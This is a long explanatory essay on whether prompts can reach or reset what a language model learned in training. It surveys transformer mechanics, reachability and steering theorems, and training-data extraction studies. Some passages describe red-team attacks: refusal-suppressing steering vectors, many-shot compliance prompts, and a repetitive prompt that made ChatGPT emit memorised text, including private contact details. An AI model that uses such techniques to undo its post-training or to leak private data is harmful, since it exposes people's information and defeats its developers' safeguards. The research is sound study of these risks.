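# Whether a prompt can reach or reset what a neural network learned in training, and what is known about unlearning

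## What a neural network stores and what an input can change

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. A user gives the trained model an input, called a prompt, and gets text back. The wording of a prompt can change the output a great deal, and some users and writers have concluded that a well-chosen prompt can reach the model's deepest learned representations, or even return the model to an earlier or more basic state.

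A prompt can be thought of as an address for something the model learned in training. In October 2023 the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, writing as fchollet in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, compared a model to a database of "vector programs", learned transformations such as rewriting a poem in Shakespeare's style, and a prompt to a query that fetches one of them. In this analogy the space of programs is continuous, so a slightly different wording fetches a slightly different program, and people have to search for the wording that works best. He offered this as one mental model among several. The forum essay *On the geometrical nature of insight* similarly describes a few words as coordinates that activate features inside the model. A less credible claim appears in *The Veiled Prime V2 Prompt*, where dmccreary reproduces a prompt whose promoters promise that it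 "activates deeper memory loops" in ChatGPT. A language model has no part that fits that description.

The strongest reasonable version of the claim is that the weights store a great deal that seldom appears in the model's output, that the input determines which of it is used, and that some inputs bring out material that later training has suppressed.

Early experimental evidence supports the idea of selection. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, translate French into English, and scored the results with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On the larger of two versions, a prompt in OpenAI's original format scored 18.7 with no worked examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer prompt, just the names of the two languages with colons, scored 33.3 with no examples. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach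 French, so the examples must mostly have indicated which task to do, and a better label did that without them. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, though. It covers one task, and the smaller version scored slightly higher with ten examples in the old format (25.1) than with the plainer prompt and no examples (23.5). OpenAI's own 64-example score for the larger version, 38.3, was also higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained.

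### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each number corresponds to one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is the vector that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to.

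Each layer then does two things. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three weight matrices. It compares the query at "is" with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and where the match is close it adds more of the corresponding value to the stream at "is". In this way something about France gets to the position where the next word has to come out. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately, with a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and another matrix multiplication. Leaving out normalisation and the division of attention into parallel heads, the two steps for the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ are

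$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} W_V h_j, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_i)$$

where the $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention shares, positive numbers that sum to one and depend on the match between query $i$ and key $j$.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have one of the highest probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, reusing the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens.

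The weights $W$ appear only on the right-hand side of the two formulas, so the computation reads them but never changes them, while the $h_i$ change at every step. Copies of the weights made before the prompt and after the answer would be identical. This is also true when a prompt seems to teach the model something. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes prompts with no examples, one example and several examples, and states for each: "No gradient updates are performed." A gradient update is the step by which training changes weights.

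One line of theory appears to contradict this, and people who believe in deep prompts could fairly cite it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a piece of context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a small change to the block's weights. Let $a$ be what attention hands to the feed-forward network for the current token without that piece of context, and $a + \delta$ what it hands over with it. If $W$ is the network's first weight matrix, then in the simplest case the change is

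$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a$ confirms this. Since $a^{T}a = \lVert a \rVert^{2}$, the result is $Wa + W\delta = W(a+\delta)$, which is what the unmodified network would have computed with the context present. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to newer designs. In its tests on Google's open model Gemma 3, a patched model without the context generated the same tokens as the original model with it.

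But Dherin and colleagues stress that the patch only describes the computation, and the hardware never applies it. The patch also depends on $a$, so it differs for each token, and without the context $\delta$ is zero, which makes the patch zero too. Somebody with access to the weights could compute such a patch and write it in, but that would be editing the model rather than prompting it.

### Where information sits, and for how long

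Much of the confusion about what a prompt does to a model comes from treating several kinds of storage as one "memory".

| Where | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What training put there | Until someone trains or edits the model, or loads another file |
| Activations | The numbers computed for the input in hand | Usually a fraction of a second |
| Working state | Stored attention keys and values or, in recurrent models, a hidden state | At most about as long as the session; software can rebuild it from the text |
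| Conversation text | The tokens themselves | Until someone deletes the chat; the model sees only what fits in its context window |
| External memory | Notes or summaries that a product saves | Across sessions, until the user or the provider removes them |

The last row explains many cases in which a chatbot seems to have changed permanently. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024, and a background process has also drawn on past chats since April 2025. *Dreaming* announced a further version in 2026. The feature adds context to later conversations without changing the weights, so a user who once told the chatbot to adopt a persona may see traces of it in a new chat. OpenAI warns in its help pages that deleting the old chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. Users can switch off the "Reference saved memories" setting.

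Some research designs do update weights while processing input. In a test-time training layer, the working state is a small neural network, and every token triggers a training step on it. *ParaTTT* (2026) writes each of this network's weights as $W_0 + \Delta W_t$, where ordinary training sets $W_0$ and $\Delta W_t$ returns to zero at the start of every sequence. *TNT* (2025) calls these two parts slow weights and fast weights. *Titans* (2025) belongs to the same family. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt it and found that updating only the memory, with the rest of the network frozen, was not enough for meaningful learning. In *ParaTTT*'s scheme, at least, the fast weights behave like working state, because the input changes them and the next sequence starts without those changes.

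A single chat with a commercial model does not change its weights, but a developer can later train the model on users' interactions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did well does not alter it, because developers adjust the weights in big chunks before release. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh complains that the laboratories throw away their most valuable data by not learning from deployment. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does learn from it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with its coding model Composer, turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. Cursor has done something similar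 with its autocomplete model, and calls the approach unusual. So by 2026 at least one commercial product had weights that changed within a day in response to its users' behaviour. No individual prompt causes such a change, because the signal is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see any progress, and the company decides whether to release the new weights.

### What post-training leaves in place

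If a prompt can only select from what the weights hold, its effect depends on what training put there. Developers train an assistant in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous range of documents, including novels, code, forum arguments, and both good and bad medical advice. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In post-training, the developer feeds in dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts the weights to make the assistant's replies more helpful, accurate, and harmless.

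Post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced, and there is decent evidence that it reuses much of what the model learned in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt contains enough sample dialogues (one early version used fourteen). They also cite work finding that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more readable features, usually still works on the post-trained model when it was trained on the base model.

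*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests this more directly. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a character trait. The study extracted these vectors from checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) made early in pretraining. Adding them to the finished assistant's activations still pushed its behaviour towards the same traits. According to the paper, post-training changes only how strongly a trait is expressed ("only tunes its volume"), and most of the weakening happens when the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. An assistant that is never rude may therefore still have the capacity for rudeness. But adding vectors to activations, known as activation steering, requires access to the model's internals, so the experiment shows that the direction survives without showing that a user's words can bring it out. Marks and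 colleagues do cite a finding that certain conversations, such as emotional ones, move models away from the region of activations typical of the Assistant, which may be part of what users describe when they report an "awakened" model.

Marks and colleagues themselves warn that post-training creates some new representations, and that reused ones may be easier for current tools to find. *Story Imprinting* (2026), which studies how assistants take on traits from characters in stories, found that models acquired quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated cue. These quirks probably don't come from a coherent character learned in pretraining. Training can also make a network abruptly lose something it learned earlier, an effect researchers have known about for over 35 years and call catastrophic forgetting. It is reasonable to assume by default that an assistant may still hold what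 it rarely shows, but somebody has to check whether it holds any particular piece of knowledge.

### What "reach" and "reset" can mean

Reaching an output or internal state means finding an input that makes the model produce that output or enter that state. The output might be a particular poem, and the internal state might be activations at some layer that are close to a chosen vector. An input can reach an output without reaching a particular internal state, because quite different activations may lead to the same next word.

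"Reset" has three meanings, and most of the trouble with the popular claim comes from sliding between them.

Restoring earlier weights means replacing the current numbers with a saved copy, which is easy for anyone who has the files. AMD's open model Instella-MoE comes with checkpoints from every major stage of its training, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), and *Represented but misread* (2026) used similar releases to follow models such as OLMo 2 7B from the base version through each step of post-training. A prompt cannot restore earlier weights, because an ordinary input does not write to the weights and the finished model contains no backup. Training changes the numbers in place, so the old values are lost unless somebody saved them.

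Reverting to earlier behaviour is a reset in a looser sense. A man who lost his village accent in the city may slip back into it on the phone to his mother, but this doesn't undo his years in the city. Similarly, an assistant given a fragment of a web page may continue the page as a base model would instead of answering the user, while still using all its post-trained weights. Unlike with the first kind of reset, it is an open question whether a prompt can cause this kind, how completely, and in which models.

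Opening a new chat clears the working state. The model no longer uses the stored keys and values of the old conversation, and starts again from its weights and whatever text the product gives it. Shortening a conversation is no substitute. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far assistants drift from their usual manner in long coding sessions, across 23 models from 10 organisations, and found that compaction, which condenses the session so far, did not reliably remove the drift. A single added prompt largely restored the assistant's register. The prompt added text to the session without clearing anything, although a user might call the result a reset. The behaviour it brought back was that of the post-trained assistant.

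## Mathematical results on what prompts can and cannot reach

A prompt cannot rewrite a model's weights, but for every output there may be some prompt that produces it. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) states this idea precisely using control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots. The text already in place is called the initial state, and the prompt a user adds is the control input. The reachable set contains every output that the model would produce for some choice of prompt. Text the user types doesn't count as output. A model is controllable if the reachable set contains every possible text, whatever the initial state.

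Nobody can check every possible text, so Bhargava and colleagues tested single tokens. They took passages from Wikipedia as initial states and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for the next token. On a panel of open models that included Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that came next in the real article, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens the model already rated most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer moved some tokens from the bottom of the model's ranking to the top.

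This was early evidence that prompts can strongly influence a model's output, though it covered only a single output token. The models were base models from 2023, and the best search methods of the time used gradients, which chat users can't see. The percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable. The same paper also limits what prompts can reach, with a theorem that gives a condition any reachable output of a single attention head must meet.

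If a model always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so short prompts cannot produce every longer output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $50{,}000^{10}$ prompts of up to ten tokens but $50{,}000^{11}$ outputs of eleven tokens, so the prompts can reach at most about one in 50,000 of those outputs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove more generally that for any transformer, hard prompts (those made of real tokens) cannot reach some answers once the answers are long enough compared with the prompt. So when a ten-word prompt produces a whole page of a particular novel, most of that page has to come from the weights.

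The important question is whether a prompt can make a given output likely. A language model gives every token some probability, so with random sampling any text could follow any prompt, but the chance of getting a particular text this way is usually extremely small.

### An input for every output

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, dropped the limit on length, and also the requirement that the input be text. They treat a network as a function from vectors to vectors and ask whether it is surjective, which means that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. The standard building block of today's transformers is surjective, and the proof is short. The block has the form

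$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

where $f$ is either attention or the feed-forward network, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length and then applies a learned stretch and shift. Pick any target vector $y$. An input $x$ produces it exactly when

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Because of the rescaling, $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ stays within a fixed distance of zero however large $x$ gets. Since $f$ is continuous, the size of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some number $M$. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius $\lVert y \rVert + M + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. That point satisfies the equation, so it is an input that produces $y$.

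The function $x + \sin x$, which adds a bounded term to $x$, shows the idea with ordinary numbers. It has no jumps, and its values are unbounded in both the negative and positive directions, so it reaches every real number.

Composing surjective functions gives a surjective function, so a stack of surjective layers is also surjective. The "$x\,+$" is essential. Without it, softmax attention is not surjective for a substantial range of weights, and neither are two-layer feed-forward networks with the common nonlinearities ReLU and GELU. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so if all the weights leading to one output coordinate are positive, that coordinate cannot fall below a fixed value. A block that normalises after the addition, as the original transformer did, cannot produce every vector either, because normalisation confines its outputs to a limited surface. Retention, a simplified attention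 without the softmax, is surjective for almost all weights (up to a negligible set of outputs).

The proof assumes only that $f$ is continuous, so it applies equally to an untrained network with random weights and has no bearing on what a model has learned. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the identity function, which copies its input, is also surjective.

Jiang and Haghtalab illustrate this with an experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used 45 target texts: 20 sentences from New York Times articles of 2025 and 25 strings of random words. For each position in the target, they adjusted an input vector by gradient descent until the last layer's output at that position decoded to the right token. This worked for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token. GPT-2 cannot have seen the 2025 sentences in training, so their content came from the optimised vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab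 conclude that people should be careful about inferring from a model's output alone that a text was in its training data, especially if the input was unusual.

The paper's subtitle, *Can you elicit any behavior from your model?*, invites a yes that the theorems do not support for a chatbot. The inputs they guarantee are arbitrary vectors, which need not be anywhere near a real token. The proof also gives no efficient way of finding them, and Jiang and Haghtalab expect that training makes some outputs reachable only through very large or strange vectors. Whoever searches for such an input has to know the target in detail already, so the method cannot bring out a secret. (There is a partial exception. If an attacker can force the opening words of an answer, the model may go on to supply content that the attacker did not know.)

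A chatbot's output also becomes part of its next input, and Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a simple model of this process. Each layer can move the vector at a position by at most a fixed amount, so the whole stack can move it by at most some constant $C$. If the output vector $b_1$ becomes the next input, the following output $b_2$ must lie within $C$ of $b_1$, so no prompt can produce a pair further apart. Real models feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead of the raw vector, so this simple model doesn't describe a chatbot exactly. Still, the result shows that the surjectivity theorem can't be applied directly to generated text, a limitation Jiang and Haghtalab call "arguably reassuring".

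The theorem is more relevant where inputs really are continuous. For one common design of robot controller, almost any sequence of movements, however dangerous, has some sequence of observation vectors that would cause it.

### Internal states that no text produces

A user's prompt consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle write all prompts in a numbered list. Activations are vectors of real numbers, and no list can contain all of those, so most points in activation space correspond to no prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) applied this reasoning to activation steering to study whether any prompt could put a model into the same internal state as an added steering vector does.

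Their answer builds on an earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations, a property called injectivity. The proof treats the squared distance between the activations for two given prompts as a function of the weights. If the network consists of suitably smooth parts, this function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Randomly drawn initial weights fall outside such a set with probability one, and this remains true of the weights after a finite number of training steps.

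Mishra and colleagues extend the argument to steering with three theorems. If someone draws the steering vector at random, the probability that a steered activation equals the activation for a given prompt is zero, and because the set of possible prompts is countable, the probability of matching any of them is also zero. In practice, people usually run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. Although the resulting vector depends on the same weights as the activations, the probability of a match is still zero, provided that the prompts in the sets vary in length and wording. The remaining theorem covers an adversary who picks two prompts and sets the vector to the exact difference between their activations. This forces a match at one token position, but the match almost surely breaks at the next.

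Mishra and colleagues tested three small open chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one steering vector that suppressed refusals and another that added a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. They searched for a matching prompt with an inversion algorithm called SipIt, which tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until the resulting activation matches the given one, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. Taking the nearest token at each position instead mostly gave back the original prompt, and the model replied to it as it would without steering.

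This evidence is weaker than it looks. SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original, and a steered activation is made by adding something to an ordinary one, so it is not very surprising that the original prompt comes out nearest.

The second test allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 worked examples in front of a request, each showing compliance with something the model would normally refuse. With 32 or 64 examples the Llama model refused less often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, and the closest match came with no examples. In the other two models the distance varied less with the number of examples and was never small. An automatic prompt optimiser did no better. It tended to write prompts that dictated part of the desired answer, and the activations still didn't match. In a further check, the Llama model copied out a steered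 answer word for word when told to, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones.

The theorems have limited meaning for a user, because quite different internal states can lead to the same text. They rule out only an exact match between an activation produced by a prompt and a steered one. An activation that differs from the steered one in the tenth decimal place counts as a mismatch, though it would almost certainly lead to the same next word. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can get. The distances they measured were large, but they searched only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

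The theorems also describe an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision. If an activation consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, it can take $2^{32{,}768}$ different values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 2,000 tokens, so some long prompts must share an activation exactly. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover rounding, though the tests came out much the same on a Llama model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Rounding does not make a match with a steered state likely, but for a network on a real chip, the claim that no matching prompt exists is very plausible but unproved.

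### How both results can be true

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for every output vector, some soft prompt (a sequence of freely chosen vectors) produces it. Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no text prompt produces a steered activation. Both results can hold because text prompts are limited to a discrete set of inputs, as the function $x + \sin x$ illustrates. If $x$ can be any real number, the function takes every real value, including 10.5. If $x$ must be a whole number, the function gives 9.46 at 10, 10.00 at 11 and 11.46 at 12, and it never equals 10.5.

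The surjectivity theorem implies that a prompt can reach a steered state if one can freely choose the vector at every position. Mishra and colleagues tried soft prompts, placing one to fifteen optimised vectors before an ordinary request, and could not reproduce the steered answers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they optimised only the prefix, and gradient descent may have missed a better one.

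Experiments that steer activations or optimise input vectors can show that a network is able to produce some behaviour. Showing that words can make the network produce it takes separate evidence, so these experiments alone do not establish that the right words can reach anything inside a model.

### The difficulty of finding a prompt

A suitable text prompt may exist but be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that the following problem is NP-complete: given a transformer, a set of questions with required answers, and a limit on the prompt's length, decide whether some hard prompt makes those answers likely enough. (Formally, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the required answer, has to stay below a chosen threshold.) A proposed prompt is easy to check by running the model. Deciding whether one exists is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment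 of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain type. For any such formula, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task with a single question and answer, for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none can. But the result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses artificial transformers. Trained models may be much easier to search, and the searches by Bhargava and colleagues usually succeeded, though only for single tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that an attacker only needs some cases to be easy. The result therefore probably rules out a general method that quickly finds the right prompt for any model and any goal. It does not guarantee that a particular model is hard to search, and it leaves open how hard it is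 to find a deliberately planted trigger.

Some tasks are beyond the reach of hard prompts. Yu and colleagues show that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can give every possible set of answers with low loss, even if a new prompt is chosen for each set of answers and its length can grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. This is because one prompt has to work for all the questions in the set. A longer prompt takes up more of the model's attention, which makes the outputs for different questions more alike. When the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. A prompt far shorter than the answer loses influence as the answer goes on. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. Commercial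 assistants with very long system prompts still give different answers to different questions, so in real models the answers must become nearly identical only when the prompt is extremely long relative to the answer.

A prompt that works on a few cases may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues derive how many examples one needs before a prompt's success rate on them is a reliable guide, and the number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. By their formula, a ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 requires about 94,000 examples to be 95% sure that the measured rate is within ten percentage points of the true rate. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a prompt written before looking at the examples needs far fewer. This concern applies to prompts found by searching through a great many candidates, for which a few successes are almost no evidence.

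### Prompts as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what the model learned, which counting and complexity arguments leave out. It treats pretraining as training on many tasks. The network receives a sequence with no label for the task that produced it, and has to predict each next token. The best possible strategy is Bayesian. It keeps a weight for every task $\tau$, raises the weights of tasks that fit the sequence so far, and uses those weights to average the tasks' predictions.

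$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

On this view a prompt is simply evidence. It shifts the weights $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$ between tasks, and cannot add a task or change the rule for updating. (These weights are beliefs about the task, and have nothing to do with the weights of the network.)

Coins make this concrete. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a coin whose bias, its probability of heads, is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, a formula known as Laplace's rule. A prefix of $H$ heads and $T$ tails just adds to the counts:

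$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{H+h+1}{H+T+h+t+2}$$

Prompting works if the new task is a single coin with bias 0.2. A prefix of 20 heads and 80 tails brings the forecast to 21/102, or about 0.206, and a few more flips hardly change it. A longer prefix can bring the forecast as close to 0.2 as desired.

Now suppose half of the new sequences come from a coin with bias 0.2 and half from a coin with bias 0.8. Training covered both coins. Before any flip, the right forecast for heads is 0.5. After one head, the 0.8 coin is four times as likely as the other, so the right forecast is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. After ten heads, the coin is almost certainly the 0.8 one, so the right forecast is 0.80 and stays there as long as heads keep coming.

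| Probability of heads | Before any flip | After one head | After one tail | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: half 0.2 coins, half 0.8 coins | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.800 |
| Predictor with no prefix | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.917 |
| Prefix of 2 heads and 2 tails | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.813 |
| Prefix of 8 heads and 4 tails | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.792 |

The predictor starts well with no prefix but then overshoots, because it still allows for coins with a bias above 0.8. A prefix of two heads and two tails reduces the overshoot after ten heads, but makes the predictor respond too slowly after one. With the lopsided prefix in the last row, the predictor comes close to both targets, but its initial prediction is wrong and it still favours heads after a tail.

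No other prefix produces the target forecasts. For the forecast to start at 0.5, the prefix must contain equal numbers of heads and tails, say $k$ of each. The forecast after one more head is then $(k+2)/(2k+3)$, which is at most two thirds, below the required 0.68. This happens because the predictor's beliefs about the bias form a distribution with a single peak. Flips can shift or narrow that peak, but the target requires two separate peaks. So even when training has covered every component of a task, there may be no prompt that makes the model do the task properly.

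A prompt cannot reach tasks that differ in kind from everything in training. For example, if the flips of every training coin are independent, the ideal predictor's forecast depends only on how many heads and tails are in the prompt, so no prompt will make it predict that heads and tails will alternate.

Genewein and colleagues checked the theory on two small networks trained on such coin sequences, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent design). For the single coin with bias 0.2, none of the 64 possible prefixes of six flips reached the optimum, but a soft prompt of six optimised vectors did. For the two-coin mixture, no prefix reached the optimum, not even a soft prompt, and lengthening the soft prompt from 6 vectors to 25 made no difference. Retraining all the weights did reach the optimum on both networks. LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable matrix of low rank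 to existing weight matrices, also reached it on the transformer.

This is compatible with the proof by Dherin and colleagues that a piece of context acts on a transformer block like a temporary change to its weights. That change is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, but it is otherwise similar to the matrices in the LoRA experiment, which have rank four. LoRA training can choose any matrix of that rank and then applies it to every input, while a prompt can produce only the changes that the model's existing attention weights compute from it.

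With an optimised soft prompt, a transformer with random weights came fairly close to the best possible predictions, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of random bias, as long as the sequences were no longer than the 50 flips used in tuning. The untrained LSTM hardly responded. So bringing out a skill with a soft prompt doesn't by itself show that the model learned the skill in training. The general limits of soft prompts are unclear. Yu and colleagues cite proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer reproduce any finite set of answers, in settings that allow changes to the embedding layer. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Petrov and others in which tuned prefixes could bring out a trained model's existing skills but not teach it new ones.

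The Bayesian picture also suggests that a prompt could bring back behaviour from before post-training if enough of its tokens fit that behaviour better than the assistant's. Suppose post-training has cut the weight on a base model's way of continuing text to one in a million, and each token of some prompt is twice as likely under this older behaviour as under the assistant's. Twenty such tokens make the odds about even, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Tokens that fit the assistant better shift the odds back. If the weight were exactly zero, no prompt could restore the older behaviour.

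These numbers are invented, and real models only approximate the ideal. Genewein and colleagues warn that limited data, imperfect training and unusual inputs can make a network deviate from Bayesian behaviour, and that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the largest models. A large language model might well handle the two-coin task if the prompt described it in words, because its training text contains many such descriptions.

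## Studies that extract memorised text and facts by prompting

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, which is the best evidence that prompts can get a model to output what it learned in training. A model could write a plausible scene about a school for wizards from general knowledge, but several pages that exactly match *Harry Potter* are too specific to produce that way.

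### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard test for memorised text takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix). The tester must already have the passage. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes "discoverable" passages, which this test can find, from "extractable" ones, which someone without the training data can get the model to output.

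A yes-or-no test ignores the fact that models usually pick their tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculate the probability that the model produces the whole suffix:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, the model has to give each of 50 consecutive correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average. As a check, they ran the test on a novel published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every suffix had a probability at least a trillion times smaller than the threshold.

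It is easy to mistake other abilities for memory when a model reproduces a text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT repeating a Star Trek quotation that was probably in its training data, and then repeating original prose that was not. Both texts were in the prompt, so ChatGPT could copy them without having memorised them. The example is deliberately silly, but the paper finds the same problem in realistic tests. It recommends always comparing training passages with similar passages from outside the training data.

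*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise, which range from 0.1% to 10%.

### What makes a passage extractable

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorisation increases with model size, how often a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the prefix used to prompt the model. Each relationship is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of memorisation. The effect of size was also clear in other model families, but the effect of repetition was less regular.

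The effect of repetition can differ greatly between models. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the open model Comma gave the exact continuation in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times (though only 26 of the test passages were that common). For OLMo 3, another open model, the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%.

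Longer prefixes can extract much more memorised text. Cooper and colleagues measured what share of a book's text lay inside at least one extracted suffix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B, the share was about 12.5% with prefixes of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with prefixes of 800. In the Bayesian picture of prompting, the extra text is further evidence about which document the model is continuing. But the gains levelled off, and long stretches of some other books in the training data could not be extracted at any prefix length tested.

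### Random prompts and ChatGPT

Before 2023, researchers attacking GPT-2 without using its training data had confirmed only about 600 memorised passages, largely because they had to check each candidate by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the checking. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the models' published training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of each model's output tokens were in these matches. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different matching 50-token sequences.

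Nasr and colleagues compared the random prompts with the standard test on one of these models, GPT-Neo 6B. Even after several hundred billion tokens of output, random prompting had recovered only about 35% of the passages that the model completed when given the true prefix. It had also recovered some that the standard test missed. Both methods therefore miss some memorised text and give only lower bounds on the total.

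For $200, Nasr and colleagues used a certain kind of repetitive prompt to extract more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT, which was then based on the model gpt-3.5-turbo. With ordinary random prompts, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to passages they could find in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The repetitive prompts made the model drop its chatbot style, possibly because the repetition acts like the marker that separates documents in pretraining. Much of the resulting text was nonsense, but memorised text appeared about 150 times as often as in the model's normal output. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters, and some passages included private individuals' contact details.

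A follow-up test shows how much memorised text post-training had concealed. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave it the beginning of each in an ordinary prompt. It completed the last 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases. A related model with less conversational post-training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did so in 75%. Nasr and colleagues infer that both models memorised the passages in pretraining and that post-training did not remove them.

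This is fairly strong evidence that a prompt can reset a model, in the sense of making it revert to earlier behaviour. The effect was limited, though, because the researchers could not choose which passage they got, and the prompt didn't work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with the problem before they published.

### Whole books

Average rates of memorisation can hide extreme cases. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. In more than 3,000 experiments, they moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time.

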